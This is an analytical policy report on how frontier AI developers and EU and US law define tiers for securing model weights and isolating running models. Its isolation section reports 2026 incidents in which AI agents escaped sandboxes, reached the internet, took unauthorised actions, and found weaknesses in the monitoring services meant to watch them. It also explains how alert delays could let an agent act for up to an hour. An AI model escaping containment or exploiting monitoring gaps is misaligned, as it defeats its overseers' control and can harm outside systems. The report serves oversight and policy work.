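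The controls are fairly demanding. Under Anthropic's October 2024 plans, more than one person had to approve access to the weights, and access was temporary and carried the fewest permissions possible. Employees' computers would run only approved software. The company also planned decoys, including fake model weights, to expose intruders, and regular sweeps of its offices for listening devices. It put ASL-3 into effect with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025) and also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

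The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and the Anthropic Risk Report of February 2026 still lists weight security among the measures for ASL-3 models. Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological or chemical weapons and for models that can automate AI research, but it doesn't promise to reach SL4 alone.

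Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP made stronger commitments. Version 2.2 required at least an ASL-4 security standard, able to stop theft by states, for the most advanced research models. Anthropic had also committed to pausing if it couldn't implement the necessary measures. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of the old commitments only make sense if competitors match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher ASLs to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined their purpose.

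The SL4 recommendation for research models may also be too low for its own aim, which is that developers make a strong argument that theft won't help even teams backed by top-tier states to cause a catastrophe. SL4 covers these states' standard operations, but a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which falls under SL5. Anthropic partly allows for this by basing the requirement on the strongest plausible attacker. It excludes attackers bound by a credible safety regime, so the required level could fall if rival states joined one.

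Google DeepMind introduced recommended security levels for its Critical Capability Levels in February 2025. The current levels are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, which replaced version 3.0 in April.

| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Google's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people who gain most from the model are unlikely to be strong thieves |
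| Help with cyber attacks | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself |
| Substantial acceleration of AI research | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, but the weights are only part of the system |
| Full automation of any Google AI research team | 4 | A thief could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

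Google's "Security Level 2+", which isn't on RAND's scale, builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These may include background checks, a team that watches for insider threats, and exercises that imitate advanced hackers. Level 3 may add controls that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, and Level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security.

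In its reasoning for 2+ on weapons, Google assumes that the thief and the eventual user are the same person. It argues that actors with low to medium resources would gain most from the model but probably couldn't mount an attack at the level of a cybercrime syndicate. But a syndicate could steal the weights and sell them to such actors, or a state could leak them. Google mentions leaks as a danger in the same entry. The extra measures in 2+ might well stop a syndicate, but Google doesn't commit to SL3, which would require them to.

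Google calls these levels the minimum that the whole field should apply, and says that its own security may commonly exceed them. It can still accept a model secured below the recommended level if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches the security that others apply to similar models. One competitor's weak security could therefore help to justify weak security elsewhere.

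OpenAI doesn't use RAND's levels. Its 2023 framework required security "appropriately tailored" to models with high or critical risk before safeguards were applied, to prevent exfiltration. The current version has a set of security controls for High models, covering areas such as layered defences, access management, suppliers and independent audits. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes, a High rating triggers these controls in all three of the company's risk categories. For AI self-improvement, they are the only response that a High rating triggers.

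The OpenAI framework describes the kinds of High controls OpenAI intends to use but doesn't rank the attackers they must stop, so it is unclear whether they should defeat a criminal gang or an intelligence service. The framework leaves the Critical controls for later. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August 2026, it also promised to recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run higher-risk tests.

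| Standard | Attackers it should stop | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-2 | Most opportunistic attackers | No list |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (version 2.2) | Criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state programmes | States that target the company, about ten state-backed groups, and sophisticated or state-compromised insiders |
| Google, 2+ | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups | No list, though Google considers stronger protection against states too costly for cyber models |
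| Google, 3 and 4 | Those of RAND's SL3 and SL4 | No list |
| OpenAI, High | Not ranked | No list |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified | Not yet specified |

### The security goal in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also requires each signatory to define a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the company expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The signatory must then adopt measures that meet the goal.

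An appendix to the Code lists measures such as encryption, limits on access to the weights, background checks and outside security reviews. A company may replace any of these with another measure that achieves the same objective. The Code also counts a model that tries to exfiltrate itself as an insider threat, so the requirement about theft also covers part of the problem of isolating a model.

These attackers are similar in kind to those in RAND's SL3, which covers criminal syndicates and insiders. The resemblance comes from the third draft of the Code, from March 2025, which explicitly required at least the SL3 goal. The final text doesn't mention any RAND level or specify how strong the non-state attacker is, so one company could plan for a lone professional and another for a syndicate with a million dollars. Because the Code also includes other expected attackers, a company whose model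 would obviously interest foreign intelligence services would have trouble leaving them out, and including them would require SL4 or higher. SL3 is therefore the best single equivalent, but a company's obligations under the Code could fall below or above it.

### Whether RAND's scale works as a common unit

RAND's security levels appear in Google's framework, Anthropic's recommendations and the drafting history of the Code. They are the nearest thing the field has to a shared scale. Google and Anthropic agree to some extent on how to apply them. Both recommend SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, and both say it has to apply across the industry.

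SL3 specifies a result and leaves the method open, which is sensible because the best defence depends on how a company works. One developer might keep its weights in a single building with no outside connection and let six people in, while another spreads them over four cloud data centres and relies on encrypted hardware. Both could correctly claim SL3. An outsider therefore learns little by comparing lists of measures. The test is whether a syndicate with a million dollars would fail to steal the weights.

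RAND published benchmark measures for each level but warned that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google quotes this warning to explain that its levels follow RAND's goals and principles rather than the concrete measures, and that its controls are "generally aligned" with the corresponding level. Anthropic uses the phrase "roughly in line with". A system meets SL3 if it would probably stop an SL3 attacker, whereas a system aligned with SL3 shares that aim but may fall short of it, and neither company says by how much.

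Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer's defences are adequate, because publishing them in full would help attackers. One example is a dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 commitments. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and that Anthropic, which promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, probably could not withstand one working for its own cloud provider. Someone at Anthropic replied that they had the impression the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, including employees of partner companies who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights.

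The dispute is partly about whether a cloud provider's staff count as outsiders, insiders or sophisticated insiders, which a clearer definition could resolve. The rest depends on contracts and technical controls that only Anthropic and its providers can see. A RAND study of compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health sectors treats security requirements, capable institutions, verification and enforcement as separate elements, and the SL scale provides at most the requirements.

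The levels also become harder to reach over time. RAND describes attackers by their people, money and access, but AI models that can find unknown software flaws let a small team do more with the same budget. Measures that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now, so a claim to meet a RAND level should include a date.

Standards that specify security measures are easier to audit than standards that specify which attackers a system must stop. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, prohibits remote access to root accounts, which have full control of a machine. An auditor can check that in an afternoon, but passing the check doesn't show which attackers the platform would stop.

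Work is under way to join the two approaches. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the American standards agency, included an SL3 standard from RAND and an SL5 "overlay", a set of changes to an existing catalogue of controls. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), published by the law firm Wiley in early August, describes a draft NIST publication on AI data centres that analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations. Until something like the SL3 standard is in use, a company can use RAND's scale to say which attackers it has in mind, but the level it claims doesn't measure how secure it is.

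### Open weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so theft is not a concern. RAND's scale has no category for these models. Rating them SL0 would suggest careless protection, when the developer chose to give the weights away. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, sets open weights aside as "a whole other situation".

For an open-weight model, a tier has to determine whether the developer may publish the weights at all. That decision has to be based on what the model can do once somebody has removed its safeguards, and it can't be reversed. OpenAI followed this logic with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and published the models after concluding that even this version didn't reach its High capability threshold, so its security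 controls for High never applied.

Meta's framework ties publication to its tiers. Meta can release a model at the moderate level, but at the high level it restricts access to a small research group until it has reduced the risk, and at the critical level it stops development. Anthropic's 2026 recommendations cover misuse through products and theft of weights but have no separate rule for publication. A developer that published a model above one of those thresholds could hardly make the argument Anthropic asks for, since every attacker would have the weights.

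Google's framework explicitly allows a model to reach a Critical Capability Level without the recommended security if Google judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The same model could therefore call for Level 2+ security as a closed product and no protection of its weights as an open one, depending on Google's judgement.

Under the EU Code, a signatory no longer has to secure a model's weights once it makes them publicly available. The Code also exempts any model less capable than a model already available for download. Google similarly allows weaker security for a model that isn't meaningfully different from public ones with weaker protection. The reasoning is sound for a single theft, because a thief gains little from stealing what is free elsewhere. Across the industry, though, each more capable open release lowers the protection these schemes require for closed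 models, including those of developers who had no say in the release.

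## Isolating a running model

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, can run programs, change files and send requests to other computers. Isolation limits what those actions can affect while the developer trains the model, tests it or lets staff use it.

### Tools, host and network

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a request, such as a command to run, and a separate program carries it out and returns the result. The developer can contain the model's actions by having the program carry them out in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

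*The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, isolates AI agents during testing. The Institute's testing software, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The model also runs outside the sandbox, so an agent that damages its sandbox doesn't affect its own weights. The connection between Inspect and the sandbox is a possible weak point, and the Institute is considering how to respond if agents ever use it to attack Inspect's code.

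The Institute classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model can use and whether it can execute code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping into or compromising the computer that runs the sandbox. Network isolation controls the model's access to the internet and other outside systems. The Institute's announcement doesn't list grades on these axes, but three hypothetical environments show why it helps to consider them separately.

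| Hypothetical environment | Tools | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written biology exam | None | Nothing for the model to run | None |
| Hacking test | Full command line and attack software | Virtual machine | Simulated targets only |
| Coding assistant for staff | Command line and code editor | Container | Company code and a list of approved websites |

A model has more to break through to escape a virtual machine than a container, because a virtual machine runs its own operating system while a container shares the core of the host's. The Institute's toolkit offers containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations.

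The hacking test in the table has looser limits on tools than the coding assistant but tighter limits on host and network. A label for it would have to give all three settings: unrestricted tools, a virtual machine, and no connection beyond the simulated targets. On a single scale from one to four, both environments might be rated three, and a reader couldn't tell which one could reach the internet.

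A level's name can also hide exceptions. Hawk, METR's evaluation platform, has a standard level and a strict one, and users can set a different level for each task. But they can also let a strict task reach any website, or use web search that runs on the AI provider's servers. So knowing that a model ran at "strict" isn't enough to tell whether it had internet access. Closing the sandbox's own network may not block that access either, because a search on the provider's servers doesn't pass through the sandbox.

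### The stages before release

Most tiers include few rules for isolating a running model because they were designed around public release. For example, OpenAI's High rating does not specify what a model may access during months of training and testing, except for a rule on large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability.

A model can be at its most dangerous during those months. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Testers also switch off safeguards because they can't measure a model's ability to attack computers if it refuses to try. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the models that broke into Hugging Face had no ordinary guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay in their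 sandbox. When the sandbox failed, the models therefore lacked the refusals and classifiers that provide much of the protection in a released product.

A developer needs test results to place a model in a tier, but it has to choose an environment before it runs the tests. The UK AI Security Institute says it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue misaligned goals. The environment therefore has to suit a model that could be more capable than the last one the developer measured.

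ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI's staff can give models access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. An assistant that can't reach the company's code is of little use to its programmers, so a tier that covers internal use has to specify which access is acceptable rather than cut the model off completely.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training obtained limited internet access from an environment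 that was supposed to have none.

OpenAI had sealed the environment that its agents left in July. In the incidents Anthropic reported, an outside company ran the environment and had left it open to the internet by mistake. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A rule against internet access would have forbidden only the Institute's setup. OpenAI needed to make its environment strong enough to stay closed, and Anthropic needed to check that the environment was closed.

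Anthropic was also slow to notice its incidents. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, the earliest occurred in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The letter concludes that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests Anthropic's systems would have caught the incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

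Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and moved high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also built a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A search of recent internal transcripts found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's sandbox to reach outside resources, though models had used various misconfigurations.

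Before it resumed external cyber evaluations, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox connects only to the interface through which the tester reaches the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it, under close human supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope.

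Anthropic also now says testers should instruct the model not to access the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access. The models in the July cases had received false information about their environment, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to question whether the systems they encountered were real. Falsely telling a model that it is isolated can therefore make a failure of isolation worse.

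OpenAI changed its training as well as its tests. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. In its August announcement, OpenAI described network controls designed to keep a single compromised workload or service from opening a path to the internet. It required the "strictest level" of safeguards for work involving Astra or cyber models. Many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new requirements.

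The September incident came after this first round of changes. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, ITHome reports, and restarted on 1 October. It now trains frontier models in what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but can communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. On the Institute's axes, OpenAI tightened network access and left tooling fairly open.

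This environment still has some outside connections because OpenAI kept a few services for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's own test agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, which gave the agents limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says it has since patched software and tightened network restrictions. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company claimed only that the agents had found no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing. Because this claim covers isolation and monitoring together, it does not rule out routes that were hard to exploit or that the monitors would have noticed.

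Monitoring takes time to work, however. Under the August arrangements, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing concerning activity. If the system identified a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore have continued for up to an hour before being paused. According to ITHome, OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A person or an automated system still has to give that order, and isolation has to contain the model until the output stops.

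The statement of 18 November divides these measures into three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes. Workloads run inside virtual machines, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI conducts a safety review before internal deployment, when employees use the model for practical work, and another before external deployment. It relies most on sandboxing and monitoring in the research stage, when it is least sure of the model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as access widens.

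It is reasonable to give a model more freedom as evidence of its alignment grows, but that evidence may be poor. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, but says that finding the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult. Alignment tests can miss such problems again, so if a review loosens isolation because a model has done well on them, the remaining limits on internal use need to work even if the results were wrong.

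### Why one sandbox can hold one model and not the next

A sandbox can become inadequate without anyone changing it. Suppose it contains a flaw that would take a skilled person two months to find and exploit. A model that can only manage a few hours of such work will probably never escape, but a successor that can do two months of work overnight probably will. Anyone who claims the sandbox is secure therefore has to say which model it is secure against.

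RAND's scale for weight security also grades protection by the attacker it must withstand, which is a person or an organisation with a budget. In isolation, the attacker is the model itself, and it improves whenever the developer trains a better one. For example, Astra's escape from a hardened browser's sandbox is a direct reason to doubt sandboxes that held weaker models.

The UK AI Security Institute says that more capable models and higher-stakes evaluations need more secure sandboxes. OpenAI's tests in the autumn show how much the attacker's strength can matter. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the company told its strongest models, including the unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, to break through its barriers, and that they used hundreds of billions of tokens trying. Some of them escaped their sandboxes. A test with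 weaker models or fewer tokens might have found nothing, even though the environment had serious flaws.

OpenAI acknowledged that more powerful models may find weaknesses that its current ones missed. A developer can narrow this gap by testing the sandbox with the same model that will run in it. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines in which OpenAI recommends having checkpoints, saved versions of a model from partway through training, repeatedly attack the environment. Anthropic's rule that the model under test should try to escape first has the same advantage. In both methods, a model tries to break out before anyone knows whether the sandbox will hold, which is why Anthropic uses a second sandbox and OpenAI requires a safety analysis first.

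Even a good test result becomes outdated when the model or the way it is run changes. Further training can make the model more capable, so a developer that tests a checkpoint in March and trains it until June has evidence only about the March version. Running more copies gives the model more chances to find a way out, and a new tool or changed network setting can alter its environment.

### What the new policies lack as tier definitions

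The August and November statements commit the two companies to real measures, but another developer couldn't use them to place a model in an isolation tier. OpenAI's "strictest level" implies that there are less strict levels, but the August statement doesn't name or describe them. Its three stages aren't levels of danger either, because a weak model and a very strong one can both be in the research stage, and a model can pass through all three without becoming more capable. Anthropic sets a default for cyber evaluations and handles exceptions case by case, without a scale.

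The triggers are clearer, but they cover only particular cases. OpenAI's strictest safeguards apply to work involving Astra or cyber models and to all other cyber-related work, but OpenAI gives no general rule for the next model. Anthropic's practices apply when partners use their own software to run cyber-related evaluations on models with reduced safeguards. A partner can easily tell whether it meets that condition. However, it depends on the type of test and the state of the safeguards, so a modestly capable model and an exceptionally capable one would both start in the same default sandbox.

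The criteria for giving a model more access are also unclear. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until improvements in its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company didn't share what those improvements would look like. The UK Institute's protocol helps people choose a sandbox, but leaves the final decision to senior staff and technical leads, case by case. That is reasonable for an organisation running many different tests, but it means that two teams could describe the risk in the same terms and choose different environments.

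The third missing piece is a test that an outsider could repeat. OpenAI's attacks on its own environment depended on unreleased models and an amount of computing power that few outside organisations could match. Anthropic's pre-run escape test comes closer, since its partners carry it out themselves. But Anthropic only advises them to test "at length", and doesn't specify a number of attempts or what would count as a pass after the tester has fixed any flaws.

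The number of escape attempts in a sandbox test matters because testers may run an evaluation thousands of times. If a model fails to escape in 100 independent attempts, its chance of escaping on each attempt could still be about 3%, the highest rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. At that rate, a thousand attempts would produce about 30 escapes. A model in an ordinary evaluation isn't told to escape, so its escape rate should be lower, but 100 failed attempts can't show how much lower. If a report says only that a sandbox passed, the result could be based on ten attempts or ten thousand.

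Outside assessors may not fill this gap soon. OpenAI has agreed to give four organisations deep access to its models and internal systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord of September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro does not describe any of the four as testing whether a model can escape its sandbox.

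## What European and American law fixes

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves how tightly to isolate their models. Legislators who want to limit that freedom can define a tier in law, so that the same duties apply to every model that meets a stated condition, or they can require each developer to define its own tiers, publish them and keep to them.

European and American lawmakers define which models and companies a rule covers, usually by setting a threshold for computing power. But they mostly leave developers to decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger protection, and what that protection is.

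*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains part of the reason. A definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court, but legislatures are slow to change it. An agency knows the subject better and can update its definitions faster. A company can revise its thresholds faster still, but it has no democratic mandate to set them.

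American policymakers have tried to make capability a legal criterion. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, defined a class of models partly by whether they could substantially help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyber attacks or evade human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, as in OpenAI's tests today. But companies couldn't use such a vague definition to determine whether they had to report to the government, so the order set a temporary reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

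California legislators made a similar retreat with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. An early version covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, however little computing power it had needed. After industry objected, legislators replaced this test with a minimum training cost of $100 million. The early version would have covered more models as training methods improved, whereas the final one would have excluded models as cheaper computing brought their training costs below the threshold.

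### The EU's class of models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act divides general-purpose models into ordinary ones and those "with systemic risk". A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also classify a model this way, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists seven criteria for this decision, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users.

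The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can contest this. A model trained with fewer operations, such as 8 × 10²⁴, can still belong to the class if it is capable enough. The American order's placeholder rule excluded any general-purpose model below its compute threshold.

The Commission may amend the compute figure and add benchmarks as algorithms and hardware improve, without a new law. It has good reason to do so, because the figure is becoming too low for its purpose. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested updating the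 figure, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or adding thresholds based on capability.

Raising the figure would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier. It would also exclude more of the models that reach dangerous capabilities with little computing power, and the Commission would have to find and designate those one at a time.

The class is a very coarse containment tier, because the developer of a model barely over the threshold has the same basic duties as the developer of GPT-6 Astra. Each must evaluate its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The Act doesn't specify which attackers "adequate" security must stop, or what a running model may access. Developers specify both in the documents they write under the Code of Practice.

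### What the Code of Practice requires of a tier

The Code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet binding duties under the AI Act. A company that signs can use the Code to show compliance, while one that doesn't has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Breaking a promise in the Code is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act, though the company loses its easiest way to prove compliance.

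Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101 of the Act). It can also demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Measure 4.1 of the Code, in the final text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. Signatories can use other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk, except for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

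The condition about capabilities excludes tiers based on computing power alone. A company may add estimates of risk or the model's propensities (what it tends to do), but not in place of capabilities. Google DeepMind's threshold for weapons of mass destruction, which refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", therefore looks incomplete on its own. Google would have to connect that harm to something the model can do, as it presumably tries to do already in its tests.

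It is less clear what "measurable" excludes. The Code accepts qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical", so it probably doesn't require a numerical score for every tier. OpenAI's late indicator for the Critical tier in AI self-improvement, a fivefold speed-up in progress, is clearly measurable. Its early indicator, a superhuman research agent, may not be measurable without a stated test.

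The Code requires a company to define a tier that its model hasn't reached. Astra has already reached Critical, OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold, so a company following the Code would need another tier above it. OpenAI's published thresholds don't include one, but it could still define one in the version it gives the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. Like the Code's requirement, Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model was meant to make the company plan for the next model before having to decide what to do with it.

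For each risk with tiers, the Code also requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory can give a range of dates or a probability distribution but must explain its assumptions. It must also outline the safety and security measures that each tier would require.

A signatory must also leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people bypass. In August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, a margin of this kind would have counted that uncertainty against the model. But the Code doesn't set the margin's size, so it is weaker than Anthropic's 2024 rule, which treated a model as over the threshold when there was doubt.

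If the risk is unacceptable, a signatory may not go ahead with development, release or use until it has fixed the problem. This is stricter than what many companies wrote for themselves, but each company still writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. One signatory could set its first biological tier at models that help novices and another at models that help experts, and both tiers would have the form that Measure 4.1 prescribes. To challenge the second company's tier, the AI Office would have to argue that it was not "appropriate", the only word in the measure that bears on where a tier should lie.

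The Code also gives companies discretion over containment measures. Its security goal lets a company state which attackers it expects, within broad categories, and introduce protections in stages as its models become more capable. The Code does not assign a specific level of weight security to any tier.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies even more on what companies write. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies check their claims. The paper argues that this produces evidence for later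 laws without committing the state too early to rules that may not work. The approach has already spread to New York and Illinois.

New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a computing-power test of company size with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

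| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations (a presumption) | More than 10²⁶ operations (the definition) | More than 10²⁶ operations (the definition) |
| Company revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million in the previous year for the fullest duties | Same as California |
| Deaths or serious injuries | No figure | More than 50 in one incident | More than 50 in one incident |
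| Property damage | No figure | More than $1 billion in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| Who can change the compute figure | The Commission | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | The legislature, with yearly advice from the office that runs the scheme |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
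| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American compute figure is ten times the European one. It includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under it by splitting the work into stages. But a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside both state laws however capable it is, and no official can decide to cover it. California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027 on whether the definitions still fit frontier models, but it can only recommend changes.

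A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model using more computing power than the law's cutoff. Only a "large" one, with more than $500 million in revenue including its affiliates, has to publish a framework. This spares smaller companies the paperwork, but the revenue test doesn't take into account how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train the most dangerous model in the country without having to define any risk thresholds for it.

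Both states define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. Besides meeting the numerical thresholds, the harm has to come from a model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

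These numbers are much lower than some companies' own. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but wouldn't meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a company threshold designed for much larger disasters may be too high.

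The laws also specify what to compare a model's help with, which the companies disagree about. They exclude harm from information only if it is publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A model's help therefore still counts when a rival's chatbot gives the same help. Microsoft and Meta include other AI models in their baselines, so they could conclude that a new model adds little danger when the statutes would count all of its help.

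The definition doesn't mention automated AI research, which counts under the law only if it contributes to one of the listed harms, for example by producing a model that evades control. A company could therefore leave automated AI research out of its thresholds, as Meta's framework does, and argue that it had still covered what the law lists.

### What a published framework must contain

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover. The company must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, how it applies safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other subjects include the use of outside assessors, incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework,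 and the adoption of national and international standards.

Two of the ten deal with containment. One is cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The phrase most naturally covers any weights the company hasn't published, including those of a model that millions of people use online. The other is the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The two correspond fairly well to weight security and isolation, but SB 53 only requires the company to describe its approach to them and doesn't set a minimum standard.

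Tiers are optional under SB 53. A company with one threshold for each risk could comply with SB 53 and still fall short of the Code once a model crossed a threshold, because the Code requires another tier above it.

A different provision requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company's voluntary promise therefore becomes an enforceable legal duty once it is in the published framework. This also rewards vague drafting, because it is much harder to show a violation by a developer that "may consider" pausing training than by one that promises to pause at a defined threshold.

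The company can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but if the change is material, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A penalty of $1 million is small next to the cost of delaying a frontier model. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine would be $600 million.

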